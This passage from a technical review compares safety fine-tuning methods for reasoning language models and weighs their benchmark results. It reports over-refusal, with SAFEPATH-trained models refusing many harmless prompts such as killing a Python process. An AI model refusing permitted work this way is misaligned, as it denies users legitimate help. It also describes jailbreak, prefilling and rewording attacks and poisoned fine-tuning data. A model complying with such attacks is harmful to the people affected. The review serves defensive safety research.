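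*SAFEPATH* compares its method with two other kinds of safety training. The first, Direct Refusal, comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and trains the model on complete refusals whose reasoning is a short fixed statement, such as "I should not answer this question!" The "safety tax" is the loss of reasoning ability that Huang and colleagues observed after safety training. The second uses a dataset introduced in *SafeChain* (2025) to train the model on long worked examples in which both the reasoning and the answer are safe and written out in full.

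StrongReject and BeaverTails measure harmfulness. For StrongReject, GPT-4o graded responses to 60 harmful requests by whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. For BeaverTails, a classifier checked responses to 1,000 prompts. MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems, GPQA has difficult science questions, and AIME 2024 has the 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. All columns except training time are percentages.

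| Model | Safety training | Minutes | StrongReject | BeaverTails | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | – | 49.2 | 41.4 | 94.8 | 54.6 | 46.7 |
| 7B | Direct Refusal | 509.5 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 85.0 | 38.9 | 26.7 |
| 7B | SafeChain | 542.3 | 32.5 | 39.3 | 92.6 | 49.5 | 43.3 |
| 7B | SAFEPATH | 4.1 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 94.4 | 51.0 | 46.7 |
| 8B | None | – | 37.3 | 36.2 | 90.4 | 44.4 | 53.3 |
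| 8B | Direct Refusal | 435.1 | 20.8 | 16.5 | 86.6 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| 8B | SafeChain | 461.7 | 17.3 | 34.0 | 86.2 | 43.4 | 36.7 |
| 8B | SAFEPATH | 1.5 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 |

SAFEPATH reduced harmful responses more than either alternative, on both models and both tests. The 0.0% on StrongReject comes from only 60 requests, so the true rate could be a few percent. The BeaverTails result, 7.7% of 1,000 prompts, is more precise. Its margin of error is under two percentage points, far smaller than the gap to Direct Refusal's 16.5%.

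When Jeung and colleagues varied the share of harmful requests in the 8B model's training set, eight harmful requests were enough to produce most of the improvement. At eight tokens each, that is 64 tokens of safety training. A model can't learn from 64 copied tokens which chemicals are poisonous or what counts as fraud, so the training must mainly make it use knowledge it already had.

SAFEPATH's advantage in training time, about 300-fold on the 8B model, comes from stopping after 20 or 100 updates, while Direct Refusal and SafeChain each ran for 10,000. It is therefore weaker evidence for the method than it seems. On the 7B model, each update took about 2.5 seconds for SAFEPATH and 3.1 for Direct Refusal, and on the 8B model SAFEPATH's updates were slower. Jeung and colleagues do not report how Direct Refusal would have performed if they had stopped it equally early. Stopping early might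 also have preserved some of the model's reasoning.

### How well reasoning survived

Jeung and colleagues write that SAFEPATH made the models safer "without sacrificing reasoning performance". That is roughly right for the 7B model. After SAFEPATH training, it solved two fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems and the same number of AIME problems, and its 3.6-point drop on GPQA is within the margin of error.

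The 8B model's score on MATH500 fell from 90.4% to 84.0%, or by 32 problems, even though it is the model whose training data included mathematics. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large, and the score is lower than with Direct Refusal or SafeChain. Its GPQA score rose from 44.4% to 48.0%, a difference of only seven questions if the test was the usual set of 198. Its AIME score fell from 53.3% to 50.0%, a difference of one problem.

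The AIME scores are also weak evidence against the two alternatives. Both lowered the 8B model's score from 53.3% to 36.7%, or from 16 problems solved to 11, and a second run could easily give a different gap. The evidence against Direct Refusal is stronger on the 7B model, where all three reasoning scores fell by about 10 to 20 points. That model's average time over the three tests also fell from 1,529 seconds to 342, so training it to refuse without reasoning apparently made it reason less about mathematics too. With SAFEPATH the average was 1,343 seconds.

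### Why the wording matters

Jeung and colleagues also used the same settings to train the 8B model on two blunter openings: a statement that the request is harmful and a refusal.

| Opening | BeaverTails, harmful | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 36.2% | 90.4% | 44.4% | 53.3% |
| "Let's think about safety first" | 7.7% | 84.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| "I think it's a harmful request." | 2.7% | 47.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% |
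| "I can't answer this question for safety reasons." | 2.0% | 75.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

With the first blunt opening, the model lost 43 points on MATH500, almost half of the problems it had been able to solve. With the second, it lost 15. A test of harmful requests alone would still favour these two openings.

In one of the paper's examples, a scoop of gelato costs 1,200 lire in Italy or $1.50 in the United States, and the model has to convert 1,000,000 lire to dollars. The model trained on "I think it's a harmful request" began with almost exactly those words and declined to help. The one trained to refuse said it had to avoid giving financial advice. The SAFEPATH model also started with its safety phrase, then mentioned using a reliable exchange rate and made a rough guess of $1,000. It then worked out that a dollar was worth 800 lire and gave the correct answer, $1,250.

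All three openings had therefore spread to a harmless request, and they differed in what came next. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the model starts with the trained phrase when it receives the request *x*, *r*(*x*) the probability that it refuses after the phrase, and *r*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) the probability that it refuses after any other start. Then

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = q(x)\, r(x) + \bigl(1 - q(x)\bigr)\, r_0(x)$$

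After "I can't answer this question", a refusal is very likely whatever the request was, so *r* is close to 1 for all requests. The result then depends on *q*, that is, on whether the model has learned in 20 updates to use the phrase only for harmful requests. After "Let's think about safety first", both a refusal and a solution are plausible, and the model can still decide while it reasons, so a mistake in the opening matters less.

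In Jeung and colleagues' measurements, the SAFEPATH phrase appeared 0.22 times per problem on MATH500, so it occurred in at most 22% of the problems. If every occurrence had led to a refusal, accuracy could have fallen from 90% to about 70%, but it fell only to 84%. With the opening "I think it's a harmful request", accuracy fell by 43 points. If the phrase caused the whole loss, it must have appeared in at least 43% of the problems. Jeung and colleagues give no count for either of the two blunt openings, so it is unclear why this one lowered accuracy more than an outright refusal did.

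The meaning of SAFEPATH's opening phrase matters because the model's later reasoning builds on it. In LookAhead Tuning's virtual preview, which the model doesn't need after training, a nonsense string worked almost as well as a meaningful phrase.

### The phrase later in the reasoning

The SAFEPATH model learned to write its phrase once, at the start, but often repeats it. It wrote the phrase an average of 1.71 times per response on StrongReject and more than eight times under an automated attack that keeps rewording a request until the model complies. Jeung and colleagues interpret the repetition as a safety check that the model repeats when its reasoning drifts towards harmful content.

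Simple repetition is another possible explanation. Language models tend to repeat phrases already in the text, particularly after brief training on one sentence. In the paper's example of such an attack, the model hardly addresses the request. It alternates between general remarks about safety and the phrase, and continues this way in its final answer. This is harmless, but it doesn't look like a check on the reasoning. Deleting each repetition as it appears and seeing whether the model becomes less safe would help to decide between the two explanations.

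Across five kinds of attack, SAFEPATH cut the success rate by 74% on the 7B model and 83% on the 8B model. The rewording attack still succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

SAFEPATH helped least in the prefilling test, which starts the model's reasoning with a fixed sentence about giving the user clear instructions, in the place where the model would otherwise write its safety phrase. Harmful responses fell from 26.2% to 18.6% on the 7B model and from 18.1% to 8.6% on the 8B model. Without prefilling, SAFEPATH lowered the harmful response rate on BeaverTails by almost 29 points on each model.

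This version of the test is also weak. Without any prefilling, the untrained models gave harmful responses to 41.4% and 36.2% of the BeaverTails prompts it uses. Adding the supposedly harmful opening lowered both rates, so the test gives little evidence of how SAFEPATH would handle a more effective one. Direct Refusal did worse than no safety training in this test, with harmful response rates of 32.2% and 25.7%.

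### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Mathematics problems are a lenient test of helpfulness because they hardly resemble harmful requests. A question like "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harder test because it contains an alarming word but is about closing a computer program. XSTest, a standard test set, has 250 harmless prompts of this kind. Jeung and colleagues report no results on XSTest or any similar test in the paper or its appendix.

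Their general knowledge tests would not have revealed the problem. SAFEPATH left both models' scores unchanged on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. But the software they used normally compares the probabilities of the possible answers without generating any text, so a model that would have refused to answer can still get full marks.

Three other groups tested SAFEPATH on XSTest in 2026. The table shows their results before and after training, with StrongReject scores where available.

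| Source | Model | StrongReject, harmful | XSTest, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Yu and colleagues | 7B | 49.2% → 6.4% | 13.2% → 54.8% |
| Yang, Yu and colleagues | 8B | 37.3% → 2.6% | 5.2% → 74.8% |
| Yang, Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 5.8% → 1.9% | 1.6% → 9.2% |
| Fu and colleagues | 7B | – | 1.6% → 41.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | 7B | 63.6% → 64.9% | 1.2% → 0.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 8B | 54.0% → 51.4% | 0.4% → 0.4% |
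| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 6.7% | 0.4% → 1.2% |

Yang, Yu and colleagues confirmed the large drop in harmful responses, but the 8B model then refused about three quarters of the harmless requests. They say their XSTest score counts both wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance with harmful requests. But all their scores are multiples of 0.4%, or one prompt in 250, which matches the 250 harmless prompts rather than the full set of 450. So the scores probably count only wrongful refusals.

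Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found the same problem in the 7B model. The two groups reported different rates of refusing harmless requests before training, probably because they judged refusals differently, but they found similar increases of 41.6 and 39.6 points.

The gentle wording preserves answers to mathematics problems much better than answers to ordinary questions that contain an alarming word. This fits the explanation above. A model that has just written that it will think about safety has no reason to treat an exchange rate as dangerous, but it easily treats a question about killing a process that way. The training data did nothing to prevent this. The 7B model was trained on no harmless prompts, and the 8B model's only harmless prompts were mathematics problems, which could teach it at most to omit the phrase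 when doing mathematics.

Qwen3-8B, a newer reasoning model, did much better. It answered few of the StrongReject requests even before SAFEPATH training, so it was presumably better at judging a request once the phrase had prompted it to reason about safety. This result is encouraging for the method, although a model that is already fairly safe has less need of it.

Yang, Yu and colleagues also found larger losses in ability than Jeung and colleagues had. On the 8B model, MMLU fell from 69.9% to 58.2%, and AIME fell from 40.0% to 23.3%, a drop of five problems. On the 7B model, MMLU fell from 63.5% to 58.2%. The models may have had to write out their MMLU answers, in which case refusals would count as errors.

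### Why one replication found no effect

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *ThinkSafe*, where SAFEPATH had little effect on harmful responses or on refusals of harmless requests. They trained on 400 harmful requests four times over, which is more training than Jeung and colleagues gave either model.

The table shows neither the benefit nor the cost of training on the phrase, probably because Lee and colleagues used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00001. Jeung and colleagues used the same learning rate, but Yang, Yu and colleagues list SAFEPATH as a method that changes all of a model's weights, whereas LoRA trains only a small added set. LoRA usually needs a considerably higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so the models may hardly have learned to write the phrase. Counting how often it occurs in their reasoning would show whether they did, but Lee and colleagues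 give no such count.

In their tests of the two alternatives, Direct Refusal cut the 8B model's harmful responses on StrongReject from 54.0% to 0.6% but raised its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 0.4% to 50.0%. SAFEPATH raised wrongful refusals by about as much in the tests by Yang, Yu and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues, even though its phrase stops short of a refusal. SafeChain caused almost no wrongful refusals but offered little protection. On Qwen3-8B, it raised the rate of harmful responses on StrongReject from 4.5% to 39.0%, and Yang, Yu and colleagues measured nearly the same increase, from 5.8% to 38.3%. Training on a safety dataset can evidently weaken the refusals of a model that is better aligned than the dataset's examples.

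Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with SAFEPATH on a much larger set of prompts from SafeChain's data. The set included harmless requests, and only the harmful ones received the safety phrase. This time, harmful responses fell from 35.1% to 21.8% on HarmBench and from 38.4% to 20.0% on adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, and the model refused only 2.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Including everyday harmless requests in the training data may therefore be enough to limit the phrase to harmful ones. The experiment covers only one model, which had few wrongful refusals in the other tests as well. Nobody appears to have repeated it on the two distilled models, where wrongful refusals are most common.

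On the same prompts, Lee and colleagues' own method, ThinkSafe, did better. They instruct the model to refuse the harmful requests, let it write out its reasoning and answer, and then train it on these complete responses with the instruction removed. Its rates were 9.1% on HarmBench and 7.4% on WildJailbreak, with 1.2% of harmless prompts refused. For Qwen3-8B, then, training on the reasoning that follows a safe opening improved on training on the eight tokens alone.

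## Keeping introductory sentences in reasoning data

When language models write training answers, they often begin with a sentence like "Certainly! Here's a clear and logically structured explanation". Dataset builders usually delete these introductions as boilerplate. Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026), in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, put them back to see whether they help. Unlike SAFEPATH's phrase, the examples in their paper don't mention safety.

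Tomar and colleagues fine-tuned three distilled DeepSeek models: the 7B and 8B models from the SAFEPATH experiments and a 1.5B model. They first used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rewrite every training answer as step-by-step reasoning followed by a final answer, with no introduction. They then wrote five introductions for each kind of task and added a randomly chosen one to 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples. All the runs used LoRA, a learning rate of 0.00001 and two passes over the data.

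The safety data were 1,000 examples from UnsafeChain, the researchers' own collection of harmful requests with safe responses. For the other tasks, they used 1,000 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 774 Python exercises from MBPP and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They trained a separate model for each combination of task and share of introductions.

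### Results by task

The table compares training without introductions and training with an introduction in every example. The first four rows show safe rates, and the others show the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | 8B | 7B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 60.0 → 64.4 | 60.4 → 62.4 | 40.0 → 40.0 |
| StrongReject | 36.0 → 41.0 | 23.0 → 26.0 | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 53.3 → 61.0 | 50.3 → 55.3 | 44.7 → 48.7 |
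| WildChat | 96.0 → 95.0 | 96.0 → 95.0 | 93.5 → 94.0 |
| GSM8K | 65.67 → 72.33 | 87.7 → 88.0 | 55.0 → 51.7 |
| MATH500 | 70.7 → 69.7 | 78.3 → 78.7 | 48.7 → 46.3 |
| MBPP (coding) | 49.5 → 50.0 | 45.0 → 37.5 | 31.0 → 30.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 64.0 → 61.0 | 70.7 → 71.3 | 17.7 → 17.1 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 39.5 → 36.0 | 20.0 → 23.5 | 5.0 → 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 56.5 → 47.5 | 43.5 → 39.0 | 31.5 → 23.5 |

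The 8B model gained the most. Its best WildJailbreak score, 66.0%, came from adding introductions to half of the examples. The 1.5B model gained little except on JailbreakBench. In mathematics, the only large improvement was the 8B model's on GSM8K, and it didn't extend to the harder problems of MATH500.

Tomar and colleagues also tried maths introductions containing the word "revised", which they credit with steadying the model's reasoning. With these, the 7B model scored 84.0%, 89.0% and 85.0% on GSM8K as the share of introductions rose, compared with 87.7% without any introductions. They describe this as a peak at a moderate share, but at that peak the model solved only four more problems than it did without introductions.

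### How much of this could be chance

The paper lists 200 prompts for each safety test, which would mean a margin of error of about 7 points near 60%. But some scores can't come from 200 prompts. A WildJailbreak score of 62.80% would require 125.6 of 200 prompts, and a JailbreakBench score of 53.33% would require 106.7. The WildJailbreak scores are all possible with 250 prompts, the number used in *SafeChain*, and the JailbreakBench scores are all possible with 300. The 12 StrongReject scores are all whole percentages. With 200 prompts, about half should end in .5, so that test probably had only 100.

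On these numbers, the 8B model's best WildJailbreak result is 165 safe responses instead of 150, a gain of 6 points. The margin of error for a difference between two such scores is about 8 points. The StrongReject gain is five prompts out of 100. On GSM8K, the model solved 20 more problems out of 300, a gain of 6.7 points with a margin of error of just over 7.

Combining the tests gives a fairer estimate than picking the best score from each. Across all four safety tests, the 8B model gave about 538 safe responses out of 850 when trained without introductions and 575 when every training example had one, an improvement of 4.4 percentage points with a margin of error of 4.5. JailbreakBench is the most encouraging single test because all nine runs with introductions beat the run without them.

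The drop on multiple-choice TruthfulQA is better supported than any of the gains. All nine runs with introductions did worse than the run without them. Across the three models combined, correct answers fell from 263 to 220 out of 600, a drop of 7.2 percentage points with a margin of error of 5.5.

None of these margins includes the randomness of training. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same fine-tune with three random seeds, harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Tomar and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their lower learning rate may have made training less variable, but a gain of 5 or 6 points from one run could still come from the choice of seed. They also describe their decoding as greedy with a temperature of 1.0, which is contradictory because that temperature normally means sampling, and sampling would add more noise.

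A larger gap is the lack of scores for the models before fine-tuning. *SafeChain* reports these scores for all three models, although its StrongReject test used 310 prompts and the judging may have differed.

| Model | WildJailbreak, untuned (*SafeChain*) | WildJailbreak, tuned without introductions | StrongReject, untuned (*SafeChain*) | StrongReject, tuned without introductions | StrongReject, best with introductions |
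|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 48.8% | 60.0% | 46.6% | 36.0% | 41.0% |
| 7B | 49.6% | 60.4% | 36.4% | 23.0% | 30.0% |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 6.0% | 7.0% |

If the scores are comparable, fine-tuning on safe responses made all three models less safe on StrongReject, and the introductions recovered only part of the loss. A developer would need to know whether the final model is safer than the original, and these experiments don't establish that.

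### The high-loss explanation

Tomar and colleagues attribute the gains to how surprising the introductions are to the model. When they trained with introductions in every example, words such as "Certainly", "revised" and "logically" mostly had losses of about 9 to 13, while the average over all tokens was between 1.8 and 3.6, depending on the task. They argue that these few tokens, which they call "alignment anchors", receive unusually large updates under the cross-entropy loss and so strongly influence how the model begins to reason.

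A high loss is weaker evidence of a large update than it seems, because the gradient on a token's logit is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, and so can never exceed 1. A token with a loss of 3 has a probability of 0.05 and a gradient of 0.95. At a loss of 12.6, the figure for "Certainly" in the maths data, the gradient is practically 1, which is only 5% larger even though the loss is four times as high. An introduction therefore gets larger updates than the many tokens the model already predicts well, but hardly larger ones than any other surprising word. Tomar and colleagues also logged gradient sizes but do not report them.

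High loss also can't explain why the introductions help with some tasks and not others. "Certainly" had a loss of 9.2 in the safety data and 9.5 in the TruthfulQA data, yet safety scores mostly rose while multiple-choice accuracy fell. Tomar and colleagues suggest that a formal introduction suits refusals and step-by-step mathematics, whereas code and factual questions require exact answers. This is plausible, but it attributes the difference to what the introduction leads the model to write, not to the size of the updates.

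The losses are strangely high. A model guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.8, so 12.6 is worse than random. This can happen at the start of training, when the model assigns a high probability to a different word. But four of the five maths introductions start with "Certainly!". A model that had learned this would give the word a probability of about 0.8, which is a loss of 0.22. If the training really made large updates towards the word, its average loss over the run shouldn't have stayed so high.

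One possible reason is that the models barely learned the introductions, because they were trained using LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00001. The same combination probably explains why SAFEPATH had almost no effect in Lee and colleagues' replication. Another possible reason is that the introductions were not part of the responses.

### In the prompt or in the response

The formula for building the data is

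$$\tilde{x} = s \oplus x, \qquad \tilde{y} = y$$

where *s* is the introduction, *x* the user's request and *y* the training answer. This puts "Certainly! Here's a clear explanation" in front of the user's question and leaves the answer unchanged. An appendix repeats that the training answers are identical in all conditions. But in their hypothesis and discussion, Tomar and colleagues treat the introductions as the beginning of the response.

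The explanation depends on whether the introduction is part of the response or the prompt. If it is in the response, the model learns to write it, and the opening can produce large updates. If it is in the prompt and training uses only the loss on the answer, as is common, the introduction's tokens produce no updates of their own, even if the model gave them low probability. If the loss also covers the prompt, the updates from those tokens teach the model what a user is likely to write.

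The average losses are weak evidence for the last possibility. A loss of 2.07 per token in the maths data corresponds to a typical probability of 13%. In Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Llama-3.1-8B gave the tokens of maths solutions an average probability of 76% before fine-tuning. Users' questions are harder to predict than solutions, so including them would raise the average loss. However, the datasets and models differ, which could also explain the gap.

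If the introductory sentences were in the prompts, some of what the model learns might depend on them, as may happen in LookAhead Tuning. That would fit the lower TruthfulQA scores, but not the higher WildJailbreak scores.

Tomar and colleagues posted the paper on 4 January 2026, and there appears to be no later version or public code that would settle the question. Knowing how often the fine-tuned models start a response with "Certainly! Here's" would help, but the paper doesn't report this.

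### Large and small updates to the opening

LookAhead Tuning has the opposite aim of keeping updates to the opening small. Tomar and colleagues cite it to support their idea that short introductions steer a model towards safer answers, but Liu and colleagues attribute its effect to lower loss on the opening.

Research on forgetting mostly supports keeping the loss low. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between two kinds of unlikely token. In the first, the model spreads its probability over many tokens. In the second, which they call a confident conflict, the model confidently predicts a different token from the one in the training answer. When they left the most extreme conflicts out of the loss, forgetting almost disappeared.

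They then developed a method that multiplies each token's loss by the model's uncertainty at that point. After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three general tests fell from 81.1% to 76.5%. With the new method it fell only to 80.1%, and the maths scores were almost the same (69.4% and 69.3%). *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) similarly leaves surprising tokens out of the loss. It attributes most of the benefit of training on a model's own answers to those answers containing few such tokens.

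By this reasoning, if a model confidently starts its reasoning with "Okay", training it to start with "Certainly!" instead should damage it. This could explain the decline on TruthfulQA.

Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest how large updates can harm one model and help another. They compared the ordinary loss, −log *p*, with the simpler loss 1 − *p*, whose gradient on the example token's logit has size *p*(1 − *p*). For a token with a probability of 0.01, this reduces the gradient from 0.99 to 0.0099, so improbable tokens have little effect on training. They also tried dropping every token with a probability below 0.2 from the ordinary loss. In mathematics, which the models already knew well, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 22.7% to 38.2%. On unfamiliar text puzzles, where the training answers had an average probability of about 0.01, the ordinary loss worked better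 than 1 − *p*. In medical reasoning, the two losses did about equally well.

Li and colleagues did not study refusals, but the same distinction may apply to the openings of responses. A large update to an aligned model's openings can damage them much more than it can improve them, while in a poorly aligned model it can do less damage and may replace bad openings.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found such habits in two of the models that Tomar and colleagues used, as they report in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* For a request about identity theft, they fixed the first sentence of the 8B model's reasoning and let the model finish 15 times. When the sentence began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average compliance score was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the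 score was 0. The 7B model behaved similarly. They had chosen requests whose outcome depended on the reasoning, so the opening probably matters less for most other requests.

SAFEPATH is better evidence that training on an unfamiliar opening can make these models safer. It is less clear that an introduction starting with "Certainly!" would help, because it resembles the start of a compliant answer. Still, an opening can affect refusals without mentioning safety. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), starting with "I'm sorry" made a base model refuse both harmful and harmless requests, while a form of "Okay" made its refusals more selective.

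Deleting introductions can also be the right choice. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on general instructions and 256 safety examples, with and without a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" before the explanation. Without the stock refusal, Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% of the harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest prompts, up from 39%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Moving the refusal to the end of the response raised the XSTest figure to 60%, so putting it first caused many of the refusals of harmless prompts. Tomar and colleagues do not report how often their models refuse harmless requests.

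Fine-tuning both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the distilled 8B model would test whether the effect of introductions depends on the starting model, since both descend from Llama-3.1-8B. Each would train on the same examples in three versions: without introductions, with an introduction at the start of the response, and with that introduction also previewed in the prompt. The preview leaves the introduction in the response but removes most of the loss on it. If large updates make a poorly aligned model safer, the preview should remove the benefit for the distilled model. For the aligned Instruct model, the introduction should weaken refusals, and the preview should prevent most of that weakening.

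## Protecting the first tokens through the loss or at run time

LookAhead Tuning, SAFEPATH and added introductions all change the training examples. A developer can instead protect refusals without changing the training answers. One way is to add a term to the loss that penalises changes to the words in refusals. Another is to fine-tune as usual and then supply the first words of each response when the model is in use.

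### Which words PACT protects

The constrained loss of Qi and colleagues mainly protects the first five positions, whatever tokens stand there. Wang and colleagues instead protect a fixed list of tokens at every position. Their method, PACT, builds the list by comparing an aligned model with its base model. The aligned model answers harmful requests from WildJailbreak, and at each position both models compute a next-token distribution from the same preceding text. Every token *v* in the vocabulary then gets a score, which is its average gain in probability from the base model to the aligned one:

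$$d(v) = \operatorname{mean}_{x,t}\bigl[P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr]$$

PACT keeps the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top ten include "I", "can", "'t", "fulfill" and "assist". For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they include "I" and "cannot" but also "or" and the comma, so the list isn't limited to words typical of refusals.

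Boosting these tokens almost eliminated the Qwen base model's harmful responses. Boosting random tokens hardly changed the rate of harmful responses (from 33.5% to 35.0%), and banning the 50 tokens raised it to 41.5%.

### How PACT holds them in place

During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the aligned model reads the same training examples and serves as a reference. At each position, PACT takes the reference's probabilities for the 50 tokens, multiplies each by its score, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If *S* is the list of tokens, the target is

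$$q_t(v) = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, d(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} P_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x, y_{<t})\, d(u)}$$

The loss adds the KL divergence between this target and *p<sub>t</sub>*, the fine-tuned model's distribution over the same tokens, to the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{v \in S} q_t(v) \log \frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

Wang and colleagues set *λ* to 3. The target comes first in the divergence, so the penalty is largest where the target gives a token a high probability and the fine-tuned model gives it a low one.

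This loss pulls the model towards the tokens with the highest scores rather than holding it exactly where it was. Suppose the list had only two tokens, with scores of 0.04 and 0.01, and the aligned model gave them equal probability. The target would be 80% and 20%, so the penalty would be above zero even before the first update.

The formula also doesn't specify whether *p<sub>t</sub>* is rescaled to add up to 1 over the list. If it is, the loss constrains only the proportions among the 50 tokens, so fine-tuning could make all of them less likely without penalty. This doesn't seem to happen much in practice. Wang and colleagues tracked the tokens' logits over the first four positions and found that they fell quickly in ordinary fine-tuning but only gradually with PACT.

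### Harmful text in the training data

A frozen reference protects refusals less well when the training data contain harmful answers. Once a harmful answer has begun, the aligned model itself gives "cannot" a low probability, so keeping the model being trained close to it would not preserve a refusal.

PACT therefore computes a second reference from the same frozen model, which receives the answer so far but not the request. It mixes the two sets of logits:

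$$z_t = (1 - c_t)\, z_t^{\text{full}} + c_t\, z_t^{\text{no prompt}}, \qquad c_t = \sigma\bigl(I_t^{\text{tuned}} - I_t^{\text{no prompt}}\bigr)$$

Here *I* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the list. It is the smallest number of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability within the list, divided by 50. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one token, such as "I", has a low *I*. If the fine-tuned model spreads its probability much more widely than the reference without the prompt, *c<sub>t</sub>* rises and gives that reference more weight. After the first positions, PACT gradually reduces *c<sub>t</sub>*, because most refusals begin within five to ten tokens.

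Since *I* lies between 0.02 and 1, *c<sub>t</sub>* can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, so it can't be small for harmless examples as Wang and colleagues intend. It equals 0.5 when both models are equally certain, and the reference without the prompt therefore gets about half the weight on an ordinary example too. Its input also still includes the harmful words at the start of the answer, because PACT removes only the request.

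Even so, this second reference provides most of the protection. Wang and colleagues added the parts of PACT one at a time while fine-tuning Qwen on AG News, a dataset for sorting news articles by topic, with 10% harmful examples mixed in. The table shows the share of HarmBench responses that were harmful.

| Loss | HarmBench, harmful |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% |
| With a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary | 73.0% |
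| Penalty on the 50 safety tokens only | 69.0% |
| Tokens weighted by score | 51.5% |
| Second reference added | 10.5% |
| Effect of the second reference reduced at later positions (full PACT) | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens, the idea behind the method, lowered the rate by only 4 points.

### Results on four models

Most of the tests use poisoned data, with 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful requests with compliant answers. The next table shows the results for GSM8K, as judged by Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to classify unsafe text. Each set of three figures is for the untuned model, ordinary fine-tuning and PACT, in that order. Wang and colleagues count four model families, although two of the models are Llamas.

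| Model | HarmBench, harmful | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.0% / 94.5% / 29.5% | 56.6% / 81.7% / 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.5% / 87.0% / 0.0% | 73.4% / 75.6% / 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16.0% / 77.0% / 4.0% | 42.8% / 46.4% / 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.0% / 86.0% / 14.5% | 73.5% / 75.7% / 79.8% |

PACT removed most of the damage on every model and reduced accuracy only slightly. With the constrained loss of Qi and colleagues, the HarmBench rate stayed between 34.5% and 80.0%.

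The evidence that PACT helps when the training data is harmless is much weaker. When Qwen trained on AG News with no harmful examples, its HarmBench rate was 7.0% before training, 8.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.0% with PACT. Ordinary fine-tuning did almost no damage for PACT to prevent, and accuracy was 88.6% with PACT and 90.9% without it. Wang and colleagues did not test collections of general instructions such as Alpaca or Dolly, where harmless fine-tuning does weaken refusals.

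### Adding 500 safe examples instead

The simplest alternative is to add safe answers to the training data. Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the poisoned AG News data, adding 500 safe examples from PKU-SafeRLHF-QA, a collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. The fine-tuned model still gave harmful responses to 84.5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 1.0% for PACT. On StrongReject, the rates were 15.7% and 2.6%. Accuracy was 90.8% with the safe examples and 87.8% with PACT.

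So 500 safe examples can't be relied on to cancel out 500 harmful ones. They can still help a company with clean data. In the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, 500 safety examples reduced the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca by almost half. Nobody appears to have compared PACT with added safe examples in that setting.

Training with PACT also took longer (1,711 seconds instead of 1,071) and needed more memory (34.0 GB instead of 18.7 GB), because PACT also has to run the reference model with and without the prompt.

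### Safety token regularization

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, use a much simpler loss. Their method, safety token regularization, doesn't need a base model or any harmful requests. They picked three words that are common in refusals, "I", "cannot" and "can't", and penalised changes to the logits of the corresponding tokens. If *ℓ<sub>t,k</sub>* is the logit of safety token *k* at position *t*, the loss is

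$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(\ell_{t,k}^{\text{aligned}} - \ell_{t,k}^{\text{tuned}}\bigr)^2$$

In most of the experiments they protected only one word, either "I" or "cannot".

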